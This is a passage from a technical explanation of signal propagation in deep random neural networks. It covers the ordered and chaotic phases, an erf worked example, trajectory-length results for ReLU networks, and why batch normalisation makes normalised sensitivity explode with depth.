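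Tanh is an odd function, meaning that φ(−x) = −φ(x), so it contains only terms of odd degree. Without biases, the average degree exceeds 1 for any odd function that is not a straight line. A bias-free tanh network whose signal does not shrink to zero must therefore amplify small perturbations, whatever its weight variance. In this case χ_1 is the square of the nonlinearity coefficient that Philipp and Carbonell computed for a single activation function, for inputs of variance q*.

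χ_1 can still exceed 1 by only a tiny amount. Caesar gives ln χ_1 ≈ (σ_w² − 1)²/3 for bias-free tanh networks just above σ_w = 1. At σ_w² = 1.1 this is about 0.0033, so a squared distance takes about 300 layers to grow by a factor of 2.7.

### Ordered and chaotic phases

The condition χ_1 = 1 defines a curve in the plane of σ_w and σ_b called the edge of chaos, which separates the ordered phase from the chaotic phase. On this curve, distances neither grow nor shrink exponentially with depth.

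Poole and colleagues describe how a tanh network changes as σ_w rises while σ_b stays fixed above zero. When the weights are weak, the biases dominate. Any two inputs end up with correlation 1, so the deep layers retain almost no information about which input came in. At some σ_w the slope χ_1 passes 1 and perfect correlation becomes unstable, so even slightly different inputs diverge. Their correlation settles at a value c* below 1, where the biases that pull inputs together balance the nonlinearity that drives them apart. With very strong weights, c* gets close to zero but never reaches it, because the shared biases always leave some correlation. For σ_b = 0.3, Caesar places the edge of chaos at σ_w² = 1.95, or σ_w of about 1.4.

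In the chaotic phase, nearly identical inputs move apart until their correlation is c*, and inputs that began less correlated than c* move together until theirs is also c*. Their final correlation therefore no longer reflects how similar they were at the start.

### Origins in recurrent networks

The words "ordered" and "chaotic" come from the study of recurrent networks. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers analysed a recurrent model of N neurons with random connections of strength g. In the limit of large N, their mean-field theory predicts a sharp transition at g = 1. Below it all activity dies out, and above it the activity is chaotic, so two almost identical starting states soon lead to unrelated behaviour. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024) explains that the methods came from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions.

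*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) connects this work to deep learning by unrolling a recurrent network into a feedforward one. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, states the link to χ_1 almost explicitly. If the neurons keep no memory of their previous state apart from the feedback, the largest Lyapunov exponent is ln(g √E[φ′²]), a formula Clark credits to earlier work by Molgedey and colleagues. The exponent equals ½ ln χ_1 when σ_w = g and there is no bias.

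A feedforward network draws new weights for each layer, while a recurrent network uses the same weights at each step, so its activity at one time is not independent of the weights applied next. This difference could have broken the analogy between them. In *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*, Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021) point out that the central limit theorem does not directly apply to recurrent networks. Using a different derivation, they show that at infinite width both kinds of network still have the same covariances between inputs at any single layer or time step. These covariances depend only on the covariances one step earlier, not on correlations between different times. Poole and colleagues could therefore apply the theory of recurrent networks to feedforward ones.

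### A case with closed formulas

For tanh, the averages over z need numerical integration. The error function erf has a similar S-shape, running from −1 to 1, and allows exact formulas. Its slope is (2/√π) exp(−x²). Helias and colleagues derive the average for two inputs, and at equal signal size q it becomes

E[φ(u) φ(u′)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2qc / (1 + 2q) ).

The average squared slope is an ordinary Gaussian integral:

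E[φ′(√q z)²] = (4/π) / √(1 + 4q).

Now set the biases to zero and ask which weight variance holds the signal at size q* = 1. The size map requires 1 = σ_w² · (2/π) arcsin(2/3). The arcsine of 2/3 is 0.7297, so the average squared activation is 0.4646 and σ_w² is 1/0.4646, or about 2.153. The average squared slope is (4/π)/√5, or 0.5694. Multiplying the two gives

χ_1 = 2.153 × 0.5694 ≈ 1.226.

A perturbation's length grows by a factor of √1.226 ≈ 1.107 per layer. After 50 layers it is 162 times as long, while the signal's size has not changed.

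The signal size is also stable. An error in q shrinks to about 0.41 of its value at each layer. For example, a signal that starts at size 4 has size 1.50 after one layer, then 1.16, 1.06 and 1.02.

The correlation map reduces to c_l = arcsin(2c_(l−1)/3) / arcsin(2/3). The coefficients of its expansion in powers of c are the Hermite shares. The linear part supplies 91.4 per cent of the signal, the cubic part 6.8 per cent and the higher odd degrees the rest. An activation function that is more than nine-tenths linear in this sense can therefore amplify small perturbations 162-fold in 50 layers.

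Biases can move the same network through all three regimes. If the bias variance σ_b² rises and the weight variance falls to keep the signal size at 1, then χ_1 = 1.226 × (1 − σ_b²).

| Bias variance σ_b² | Weight variance σ_w² | χ_1 | Regime | Change in a perturbation's length over 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.153 | 1.226 | Chaotic | × 162 |
| 0.184 | 1.756 | 1.000 | Edge of chaos | × 1 |
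| 0.5 | 1.076 | 0.613 | Ordered | × 0.000005 |

### From χ_1 to normalised sensitivity

The growth factor describes the perturbation alone. The normalised sensitivity S_l also depends on the signal variance V_l, the spread of a unit's values across different inputs. The correlation map supplies this as well. A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, and the squared difference between two inputs is 2q*(1 − c_l), so

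V_l = q*(1 − c_l)

for data in which every pair of inputs has correlation c_l. Here both variances refer to pre-activations, and layer 0 stands for a layer in which the signal has already reached its final size.

In the chaotic phase, the correlation settles at c*, which is below 1, so V_l settles at a positive value. The perturbation variance P_l keeps growing by a factor of χ_1 per layer, so the ratio P_l/V_l grows at the same rate and S_l grows like χ_1^(l/2). In the erf network without biases, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, V_l is always 1, and S_l after 50 layers equals the raw growth factor of 162. The signal-to-noise ratio falls by about 0.88 decibels per layer.

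The result is somewhat better for similar inputs. If every pair starts with a correlation of 0.9, the signal variance grows from 0.1 to almost 1, because the network amplifies the differences between inputs along with the noise. S_l is then about 52 after 50 layers. This gain ends once the inputs are fully spread out, because the signal variance stops growing while the noise continues to grow.

In the ordered phase, by contrast, the correlation c_l tends to 1, and near 1 each layer multiplies 1 − c_l by χ_1. The signal variance therefore shrinks at the same rate as the perturbation variance, and their ratio levels off. For the ordered network in the table, with uncorrelated inputs, iterating the map gives a final S_l of about 1.32, while the raw Jacobian shrinks by a factor of about 200,000 over the 50 layers.

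A deep ordered network is still not useful, because its inputs remain distinguishable only in exact arithmetic. In the example, the distance between two unrelated inputs, relative to the signal, falls to the level of 32-bit rounding error after about 70 layers. The ordered phase destroys information by squeezing all inputs together, while the chaotic phase amplifies small perturbations until they overwhelm the meaningful differences between inputs.

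### Saturation and transient chaos

The growth factor comes from a slope, so it applies only while the two signals are close. Writing ε for 1 − c, Caesar gives the next term:

ε_l ≈ χ_1 ε_(l−1) − κ ε_(l−1)², with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* z)²].

The negative term comes from the curvature of the activation function. It is negligible for nearly identical inputs and slows their separation as they move apart. For the erf network, κ is about 0.49.

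A perturbation one thousandth as long as the signal has one millionth of its squared length. The first-order rule predicts that the two squared lengths will be equal after ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.226) ≈ 68 layers. The full correlation map shows how the growth slows down.

| Layer | Squared relative distance, first-order rule | Squared relative distance, full map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
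| 40 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 68 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 11.8 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 689 | 1.89 |

The full map approaches a maximum of 2, the squared relative distance between two unrelated signals. By layer 100, the perturbed copy is hardly more similar to the original than a random input is. Making the perturbation ten times shorter only delays this by about 23 layers.

The input-output Jacobian does not saturate, because it describes infinitesimal changes. At infinite width, it keeps growing by a factor of 1.107 per layer, however deep the network is. S_l grows the same way, since it is defined using vanishingly small noise. When S_l is in the thousands, noise that starts at one thousandth of the signal has therefore already overwhelmed the signal, while noise that starts at one millionth has not.

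Poole and colleagues use the term "transient chaos" because a feedforward network has finite depth, whereas chaos in the strict sense concerns behaviour over unlimited time. Farid (2026) makes the same point about language models in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. These models have between 6 and about 100 layers, so only finite-time versions of concepts such as the Lyapunov exponent apply to them.

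### Simulations of tanh networks

Poole and colleagues compared the theory with simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, fixing σ_b at 0.3 and trying three values of σ_w. Individual networks followed the predicted curves closely. Signal sizes often settled within 4 layers, whatever their starting value, while correlations took about 20 layers to approach their final value. Correlations also converge more slowly than signal sizes in the erf network, where 4 layers remove 97 per cent of an error in signal size but removing 97 per cent of a weak correlation takes almost 40.

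In their main test, they placed a circle of inputs in the first layer, with a radius matching the settled signal size, and followed its image through the network. With large weights, the image was badly tangled by layers 5 and 10 and spread over many more dimensions than the circle's two. At σ_w = 4, their default chaotic setting, the mean-field formulas give a signal size of about 12.6 and a χ_1 of about 2.4, so small distances grow about 74-fold in ten layers.

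The theory makes two predictions about the curve. Its length grows by √χ_1 per layer, because neighbouring points on the curve are small perturbations of each other. Its bending follows a second rule. Write k_l for the curvature at a point of the image in layer l, multiplied by √N so that the width drops out. Then

k_l² = 3χ_2/χ_1² + k_(l−1)²/χ_1, with χ_2 = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* z)²].

Stretching a curve flattens it, which is why the second term divides by χ_1. A linear network would only stretch the circle, making it ever larger and flatter. The first term is the curvature that a nonlinear activation function adds at every layer. In the chaotic phase the two effects balance, and the curvature at each point settles at a fixed value. The curve still grows exponentially longer, so the total angle through which it turns also grows exponentially.

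In the erf example, the curvature settles at about 3.3 times that of the original circle. After 50 layers, the image is 162 times as long as the circle and makes about 528 full turns, compared with the circle's one. Poole and colleagues confirmed both rules in their tanh simulations and found that the results depended little on width, although they fluctuated less in wider networks.

They also proved that a single wide hidden layer cannot do the same efficiently. If the activation function never decreases and has a bounded range, as tanh does, the length of the image of a circle of inputs, scaled for width in the same way, can grow at most with the square root of the number of units. This holds for any weights, random or trained. By this bound, making the curve 162 times as long requires at least 26,000 times as many units, whereas the deep network does it with 50 layers of fixed width.

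Poole and colleagues found further evidence in a regression experiment, where they used the outputs of random networks to fit waves of different frequencies along the circle. Deep networks could fit high frequencies that shallow ones could not, and widening a one-layer network to 10,000 units did not help. They also placed a flat decision boundary on the last layer of a random network and computed its shape in earlier layers. Some of its curvatures grew exponentially as they traced it back to the input.

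Poole and colleagues took these results as evidence of expressive power, since they show that deep random networks compute very complex functions. But the same factor χ_1 also causes signal to be lost in noise, because in the chaotic phase a network magnifies small differences between inputs whether they are meaningful or accidental. The simulations support the formula at realistic widths, but they used untrained networks, so they don't show whether this complexity is useful for a task.

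In a supplement, Poole and colleagues extend the argument to changes in the weights. If the second layer's weights change slightly while the input stays fixed, that layer's signal also changes slightly. In later layers, the original and altered signals obey the same correlation map as the signals from two different inputs. In the chaotic phase, a small change to an early layer's weights therefore becomes a large change in the function the network computes.

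### Mixing two activation functions

The transition can also come from the mix of activation functions rather than the weights or biases. Lesser and Chowdhury produced one by changing p, the proportion of Swish neurons in their tanh–Swish networks. In a wide layer, each average in the mean-field maps becomes the Swish average weighted by p plus the tanh average weighted by 1 − p. There are no cross terms because each neuron uses only one function.

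They used no biases and set the weight variance for each mixture so that χ_1 equals 1 for a vanishingly small signal. At zero the slope of tanh is 1 and that of Swish is 1/2, which gives σ_w² = 1/(1 − 0.75p), where p is the Swish fraction. The leading term of the size map then leaves a small signal's size unchanged, so the next term determines whether the signal shrinks or grows. That term's coefficient is −2 for tanh and +3/16 for Swish, and the average weighted by the mixture is zero at p = 32/35, about 0.91.

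Lesser and Chowdhury simulated networks 500 units wide and 20 layers deep, with 20 random draws for each mixture and random inputs of variance 1. The Lyapunov exponent crossed zero at p = 0.83, below the predicted value. They attribute the gap to the size of the inputs, since the prediction assumes a very small signal. This explanation holds up reasonably well. With an input variance of 0.05, the crossing moved to 0.89, and their first-order correction for input size gives 0.90. For a variance of 1, the same correction gives 0.60, so it predicts the direction of the shift but not its amount. They warn that the formula is unreliable for inputs this large.

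This transition differs from the one in Poole and colleagues' networks, where the signal settles at a fixed size and perturbations grow or shrink exponentially around it. In a mixture dominated by tanh, the signal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/l, and the growth factor gradually returns towards 1. The negative exponent is therefore an average over the layers measured, and the same rate would not continue in a deeper network.

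Lesser and Chowdhury also trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. Test accuracy on both tasks was highest at an intermediate mixture, which was close to 0.83 for digits and further from that value for clothing. They read this as a sign that the transition matters for learning. But by their own scaling argument, a network this shallow has too few layers for small departures from the transition to add up, so the benefit could equally come from having both saturating and non-saturating neurons in the same network. Training the same mixtures at a depth of 20 layers or more would help to separate the two explanations, but Lesser and Chowdhury kept these networks shallow to save computation.

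## Why do standard ReLU networks largely escape exponential growth?

A bias-free tanh network amplifies small perturbations at any weight variance that keeps its signal from dying out. ReLU, by contrast, never saturates, so larger weights scale up the signal and the perturbation by the same factor. ReLU outputs are also never negative, so every layer gives all inputs a common positive part, which makes them more alike. In untrained ReLU networks, the normalised sensitivity S_l therefore rises slowly in practice. However, very deep layers become almost linear and stop adding anything useful.

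### What changing the weight variance does

ReLU satisfies φ(cx) = cφ(x) for any positive c. Multiplying every weight of a bias-free ReLU network by c therefore multiplies the values in layer l by c^l, because each layer contributes one factor of c. This is true of both clean and perturbed inputs, so the perturbation variance P_l and the signal variance V_l are both multiplied by c^(2l), and S_l does not change. The argument holds at any width and for any weights, random or trained.

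Raw derivatives can still grow or shrink with depth in a ReLU network. About half the units in a random layer are active, so each layer multiplies the mean squared derivative by χ_1 = σ_w²/2. The signal size q changes by the same factor, because half of the mean square of a normal variable comes from its positive values. He initialisation sets σ_w² = 2, which keeps both constant.

At σ_w² = 4, the squared length of a perturbation doubles at every layer. After 50 layers it has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, so the perturbation is about 34 million times as long. The signal grows by the same factor, so S_50 is the same as at σ_w² = 2. Labatie therefore treats departures from He initialisation as a separate fault that rescales signal and noise by a common constant.

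*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) describes the chaotic phase as one where χ_1 is above 1 and the correlation between inputs does not converge to 1. A bias-free ReLU network with σ_w² = 4 has only the first property, so it does not fully fit this description. Its correlations evolve exactly as they do at σ_w² = 2, where they converge to 1.

Adding biases does not produce chaos either. If σ_w² is below 2, the signal settles at a finite size and the network is in the ordered phase. If σ_w² equals 2, the biases add to the signal at every layer, so it never settles. The edge of chaos for ReLU is therefore a single point, with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, as *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) notes. In the ordered phase, deviations from the settled signal size and differences between nearly identical inputs shrink by the same factor,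 σ_w²/2, at each layer. *Dropout Universality* (2026) attributes this shared rate to ReLU having no curvature away from zero.

### Trajectory length and the claim of exponential growth

For some years researchers widely believed that ReLU networks do stretch their inputs exponentially. The belief came from work on trajectory length, a measure that Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, developed to describe how complex a function a network computes. Let the input move along a curve x(t), such as an arc between two images. The values in layer d then trace a curve z(t) of their own, whose length is

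∫ ‖dz/dt‖ dt.

Poole and colleagues followed the same kind of length for their circle of inputs. It adds up the network's raw sensitivity along the path.

Raghu and colleagues gave lower bounds on the curve's expected length in random networks with k units per layer. For ReLU, the published bound multiplies the length by σ_w√k/√(k+1) per layer, which is close to σ_w in a wide network. For hard-tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, the corresponding factor in a wide network without biases is √σ_w. Both bounds leave out constant factors and assume that the curve keeps moving partly at right angles to the signal.

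In their main simulation, they passed a circular trajectory between two random vectors through hard-tanh networks of several widths and weight variances, and measured its length at every layer. The length grew exponentially with depth, at a rate that depended on the width and the weight variance. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) reported the same simulation and stated the theorem only for hard-tanh.

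They also measured ReLU networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The trajectories grew longer with depth, and did so faster with larger weights. But at σ_w² = 2, their convolutional ReLU network showed no exponential growth before training, and they called this surprising.

The omitted constants explain the surprise, because they multiply the growth factor of every layer rather than multiplying the bound once. In the appendix of Raghu and colleagues' paper, the ReLU factor for a wide network works out to σ_w/2, not σ_w. At σ_w² = 2 over 50 layers, a factor of σ_w guarantees that the curve grows at least 34 million-fold. A factor of σ_w/2 does not guarantee growth, only that the curve keeps at least 0.00000003 of its original length.

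The hard-tanh bound has the same weakness. With the appendix's constants, its factor is about √σ_w/2.24, which exceeds 1 only when σ_w² is above 25. But lengths grow at much smaller weights. At σ_w² = 16 without biases, the mean-field formulas give a signal size of 13.7 and a χ_1 of 3.4, so lengths grow by a factor of about 1.85 per layer.

### The proof that expected length does not grow

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, showed that expected length does not grow exponentially with depth in ReLU networks with He initialisation. They traced the missing 2 to a typographical error in the last step of the earlier proof, which the researchers who wrote it confirmed. They also objected that the conclusion of exponential growth came from unrealistically large weights.

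The proof considers a small piece of the curve with unit direction u, which the network maps to Ju, where J is the input-output Jacobian. In a random layer with n units, each unit is active with probability one half, and an active unit contributes the square of a normal random variable with variance 2/n. On average, the squared length therefore changes by a factor of n/2 × 2/n = 1. The layers contribute independent factors, so the expected squared length of Ju is n_L/n_0, the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. The expected length of the whole curve is therefore at most √(n_L/n_0) times its original length, at any depth.

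The exact result is slightly smaller:

expected stretch ≈ C · √(n_L/n_0) · exp( −(5/8) Σ 1/n_l ),

where the sum runs over the hidden layers and C is a constant close to 1 that depends only on the number of outputs. The 5/8 has a simple origin. The squared stretch of one layer has mean 1 and variance 5/n, and the average of a square root falls short of 1 by about an eighth of the variance. With 49 hidden layers of 100 units, the exponential factor is 0.74. With 199 hidden layers of 512 units, it is 0.78.

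Hanin and colleagues tested the formula on random networks with five inputs and five outputs, using a straight line of unit length as the curve. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, they could measure the output's length by finding the breaks between pieces and adding up the segments. Over 500 initialisations per architecture, the average length never grew with depth and shrank faster in narrower networks, as predicted. For wide networks it stayed close to the predicted 0.95. In a separate test with 100 initialisations each, the standard deviation did not generally rise with depth. Convolutional networks, which the theorem does not cover, also showed a modest decline.

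The theorem allows biases and applies to any smooth curve, but it holds only at initialisation. For other weight variances, the expected length changes by an extra factor of σ_w/√2 per layer.

| Activation | Result | Expected length per layer | Growth follows when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Raghu and colleagues, as published | At least σ_w (incorrect) | σ_w² > 1 |
| ReLU | The same bound, corrected | At least σ_w/2 | σ_w² > 4 |
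| ReLU | Hanin and colleagues | About σ_w/√2 | σ_w² > 2 |
| Hard-tanh, no biases | Raghu and colleagues, with constants | At least √σ_w/2.24 | σ_w² > 25 |
| Hard-tanh, no biases | Mean-field theory | √χ_1 | σ_w² > 1 |

Trajectory length is also a doubtful measure of complexity for ReLU. Raghu and colleagues found that in hard-tanh networks, the number of times units switch between linear pieces is proportional to trajectory length. In a bias-free ReLU network, doubling every weight multiplies the length by 2^L but leaves every unit switching at the same inputs.

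### Why the normalised sensitivity still rises

S_l can change even when the raw length is constant, because the differences between inputs may shrink while the perturbation keeps its size. Labatie worked out how this happens in plain ReLU networks (those without batch normalisation or skip connections) at He initialisation with zero biases.

Consider one unit in layer l, and let its pre-activation h vary across the data. Write m⁺ for the average of its positive part (h where h is positive, and zero elsewhere) and m⁻ for the average size of its negative part. The variances of the two parts add up to

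Var(h) − 2m⁺m⁻.

He initialisation makes the expected variance of h twice the signal variance in the layer below. Flipping the signs of a unit's weights swaps its positive and negative parts, so on average the two parts have equal variance. ReLU keeps the positive part, and the expected signal variance is therefore

V_l = V_(l−1) − E[m⁺m⁻],

where E averages over units and random weights. The perturbation variance stays the same on average. Dividing the two gives Labatie's theorem for a wide layer:

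S_l / S_(l−1) ≈ ( 1 − E[m⁺m⁻] / V_(l−1) )^(−1/2).

The product m⁺m⁻ is never negative, so S_l never falls, apart from small random fluctuations. It can rise by at most a factor of √2 per layer. Only units that are active for some inputs and inactive for others contribute to this growth. A unit active for every input acts as a linear unit on that data, and one inactive for every input outputs zero.

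In a ReLU network with He initialisation, the perturbation does not grow as it does in a chaotic tanh network, so S_l can explode only if the signal variance collapses.

Labatie shows that a plain ReLU network can then develop in one of two ways, both harmful:

- **Exploding sensitivity.** If S_l grows exponentially, and faster than the slow random drift of the signal size at finite width, the signal variance becomes negligible relative to the signal's mean square. All inputs shrink towards a single point, and later layers can hardly tell them apart. The proof assumes that the signal and noise sizes are lognormally distributed over random networks, which simulations support.
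- **Near-linear layers.** If the growth per layer tends to a factor of 1, and the signal, rescaled to unit variance, keeps bounded moments, then the variation between inputs collapses onto a single direction. Each further layer becomes almost exactly a linear map on the data.

Labatie used the effective rank to detect a collapse onto one direction. The effective rank is the total variance of a layer's values divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. If a layer varies along four perpendicular directions with variances 4, 3, 2 and 1, its effective rank is 10/4 = 2.5. If all the variance lies along one direction, the effective rank is 1, and the layers above receive only one feature of the input.

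The experiment used convolutional ReLU networks with 200 layers of width 512. A random first layer reduced each CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 positions and widened it from 3 colour channels to 512. With depth, the per-layer growth factor of S_l and the effective rank both fell towards 1. Plain ReLU networks thus followed the near-linear path, and S_l did not explode.

The result held when Labatie changed the data to MNIST or changed how the convolutions treat the edges of the image, except with zero padding. Zero padding creates new directions of variation, so the effective rank settled at about 2. The number of images made little difference for these networks.

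The theorem does not rule out exploding sensitivity in plain ReLU networks, so the evidence for the milder outcome is this simulation and the infinite-width calculation below. Near-linearity is also a poor form of stability, because a layer that acts linearly on all the data does nothing that the next weight matrix could not do alone.

### The rate at infinite width

The mean-field correlation map gives the growth of S_l explicitly. Consider a bias-free ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, and write the correlation between two inputs as the cosine of an angle θ. For ReLU, the average in the map has a closed form:

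c_l = ( sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ) / π, with cos θ = c_(l−1).

For small angles, this becomes

1 − c_l ≈ (1 − c_(l−1)) − θ³/(3π).

The cubic term comes from units that are active for one input and inactive for the other. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, these make up a fraction θ/π of the units. At each one, ReLU reduces the squared difference between the pre-activations by an amount of order θ², so the average reduction across all units is of order θ³.

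Since 1 − c is about θ²/2, each layer reduces the angle by about θ²/(3π), so 1/θ rises by about 1/(3π), or 0.106, per layer. After many layers θ ≈ 3π/l, and therefore

1 − c_l ≈ 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44/l².

If all inputs have the same length and every pair has the same correlation, the signal variance is again q(1 − c_l), while the perturbation variance is constant. Hence

S_l = √( (1 − c_0)/(1 − c_l) ) ≈ 0.15 · l · √(1 − c_0).

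The normalised sensitivity grows about linearly with depth. This agrees with Labatie's formula in the case that is easiest to compare, the first layer with uncorrelated inputs, where both give a growth factor of 1.211. The factor falls towards 1 in deeper layers, reaching 1.063 at the tenth and 1.017 at the fiftieth.

*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) supports the general form of the result. It states that on the edge of chaos the correlation between two inputs converges to 1 more slowly than exponentially, while the mean square of the gradient stays constant through the layers. An inverse-square law is consistent with this, but the exponent depends on the activation function. Caesar's expansion for smooth functions such as tanh has a term in (1 − c)² where ReLU has θ³. For these functions, on the edge of chaos, 1 − c therefore falls like 1/l and S_l grows only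 like √l. By this measure, a critical ReLU network loses the distinctions between its inputs faster than a critical tanh network, because of ReLU's kink at zero.

Real inputs rarely have equal lengths. A bias-free ReLU network at infinite width preserves each input's length but pulls all the directions together, so in the deep layers inputs differ only in length. The signal variance then stops shrinking, and S_l levels off. The table compares three cases, all starting from uncorrelated inputs: a ReLU network with inputs whose lengths have a standard deviation of 20 per cent of their mean, a ReLU network with inputs of equal length, and the chaotic erf network, whose χ_1 is 1.226.

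| Layer | S_l, ReLU, equal lengths | S_l, ReLU, lengths varying by 20 per cent | S_l, chaotic erf network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 162 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 4.9 | 26,000 |
| 200 | 31.9 | 5.0 | 690 million |

Inputs that differ only in length lie on a single line through zero. The one-dimensional collapse in Labatie's simulation is probably of this kind, since patches of a photograph vary widely in brightness and contrast. In the special case of inputs of equal length, the growth per layer tends to 1 but the signal shrinks towards a point instead of a line, which fits neither of Labatie's two outcomes.

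The calculation also shows that the constant part of ReLU holds the growth back. In the power series for the correlation map, this part accounts for 1/π, or about 32 per cent, of the signal size. It is the same for all inputs and lowers the average degree, which equals χ_1, to exactly 1. Without it, the average degree would be 1.47, and squared distances would grow by that factor at every layer. Batch normalisation removes this part by subtracting each unit's mean.

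## Why does batch normalisation make sensitivity explode?

Batch normalisation was meant to make training steadier, but it removes the constant part of ReLU's output that holds back the growth of S_l. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the technique in 2015, conjectured that it may keep the singular values of each layer's Jacobian (the factors by which the matrix stretches perturbations along its principal directions) close to 1. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that in wide random networks it pushes them away from 1, so gradients grow exponentially with depth.

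Batch normalisation can speed up training even though it can make a very deep network unstable before training begins. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) compares a standard convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, and finds that the network consistently trains faster with it. The paper also includes a lemma that batch normalisation gives training a better starting point, but Dannemann and Junike (2025) found a counterexample in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, so the lemma is false in general. The instability affects networks without skip connections, but most deep batch-normalised networks have them.

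### What normalisation cancels

For each unit, batch normalisation takes the pre-activations h of all inputs in a batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation s:

z = (h − μ) / s.

A trainable scale and shift follow the division, but they start at 1 and 0, so they do nothing at initialisation. The activation function then acts on z.

A bias adds the same amount to h and μ, so it cancels in z. Multiplying all of a unit's weights by a positive constant multiplies h − μ and s by that constant, which also cancels. The weight variance σ_w² and the bias variance σ_b² therefore have no effect on what a batch-normalised network computes at initialisation. These variances decide whether a tanh or erf network without normalisation is ordered or chaotic, but tuning them cannot bring a batch-normalised network to the edge of chaos.

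### The normalisation factor

Labatie held each unit's μ and s fixed and split the growth of S_l in one wide layer into two factors, one from the normalisation and one from ReLU.

Let v_i be the variance of the signal in unit i's pre-activation, and p_i the variance of the perturbation there. Normalisation divides both by v_i. Afterwards every unit has a signal variance of 1, and unit i has a perturbation variance of p_i/v_i. The square of the normalisation factor is the new noise-to-signal ratio divided by the old one:

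(normalisation factor)² = E[p_i / v_i] ÷ (P_(l−1) / V_(l−1)),

where E averages over units and random weights.

Each unit forms a random weighted sum of the layer below, so it measures the signal along one random direction. If the signal varies much more along some directions than others, v_i differs widely between units. Normalisation scales down strong signals and scales up weak ones, which also amplifies the noise in the units with weak signals.

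Suppose two units both have a perturbation variance of 0.01, and their signal variances are 1.5 and 0.5. Before normalisation, the ratio of total perturbation variance to total signal variance is 0.02/2, or 0.01. Batch normalisation scales both signal variances to 1, which changes the perturbation variances to 0.0067 and 0.02, so the ratio becomes 0.0133. The ratio has risen by a third, and S_l by a factor of 1.155. If the signal variances were 1.9 and 0.1, S_l would rise by a factor of 2.3.

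In general, the average of 1/v_i is at least 1 divided by the average of v_i, because the function 1/x is convex (its graph curves upwards). The two are equal only if v_i is the same for every unit. If the noise has about the same strength in every direction, p_i is nearly constant and the normalisation factor is at least 1. This argument is rigorous in the first layer, where the noise is white by definition. In later layers it depends on the noise staying evenly spread, which Labatie confirmed in simulation but did not prove.

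A simple case shows how quickly the factor can rise. Let the signal have equal variance along k perpendicular directions of a wide layer and none along the others, while the noise is equally strong in all of them. Then v_i is proportional to the sum of k squared normal numbers, and the average of its reciprocal is k/(k−2) times the reciprocal of its average. The normalisation factor is therefore √(k/(k−2)):

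| Directions that carry the signal | Normalisation factor per layer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.73 |

When the signal varies along only one or two directions, the average noise amplification is infinite, because some units have weight vectors almost at right angles to the signal and normalisation enlarges their noise enormously. In a network of finite width, a few such units dominate the average.

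### The activation factor

The second factor is the batch-normalised version of Labatie's result for plain ReLU networks. Let m⁺ and m⁻ again be the average sizes of the positive and negative parts, now of z instead of h. The same argument, with the variance of z fixed at 1, gives

activation factor = (1 − 2E[m⁺m⁻])^(−1/2).

Because z has a mean of zero, m⁺ and m⁻ are each half the average of |z|. That average is at most 1 when the variance is 1, so the activation factor lies between 1 and √2. It reaches √2 if z is always either −1 or 1. For normally distributed z it is 1.211, the value Philipp and Carbonell computed for a single ReLU.

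In a plain ReLU network, the corresponding factor tends to 1 because units end up active for every input or for none. Batch normalisation keeps each unit's values centred on zero, so each unit is active for only some inputs, and the factor stays above 1 unless a few inputs dominate the unit.

### Feedback at large depth

The normalisation factor depends on how the signal is spread. With depth, the signal concentrates in fewer directions, so v_i varies more between units and normalisation enlarges more low-signal units. The noise therefore grows faster relative to the signal with each layer.

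Labatie measured this in 2019 in untrained convolutional networks with 200 layers of width 512 and He initialisation. The networks matched the plain ReLU ones except that they had batch normalisation before every ReLU. Each of 1,000 runs drew new weights and 64 CIFAR-10 images, and tracked the signal and the noise through all the layers.

S_l grew exponentially with depth, so these networks fully met the definition of exploding sensitivity. The noise stayed spread over many directions, while the effective rank of the signal (roughly, the number of directions that carry its variance) became small. The normalisation factor moved in the opposite direction to the effective rank. It was noticeably above 1 in the first few layers, because the images have only 3 colour channels and so the signal starts out concentrated in a few directions. It then fell close to 1 as the random layers spread the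 signal out, and rose again in the deeper layers as the signal concentrated.

At large depth, the activation factor fell towards 1 and normalisation became the main source of growth. The normalised values z had become heavy-tailed, with most close to zero and a few very large. Since their variance is fixed at 1, the average of |z| must then be small, so m⁺ and m⁻ are small too. For example, if the average of |z| is 0.25, the activation factor is only 1.016.

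The small sample limits how heavy the tails can become. Each unit had 16,384 values (64 images times 256 positions), so no value of z could exceed 128. The average fourth power of z, which is 3 for a normal distribution, could not exceed about 16,000. With more images, Labatie found an effective rank closer to 1, heavier tails and a normalisation factor further above 1. The results changed little when the dataset was switched to MNIST, when image edges were zero-padded, or when the small constant ε that software adds to the variance to avoid division by zero was removed.

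### A cluster and one stray input

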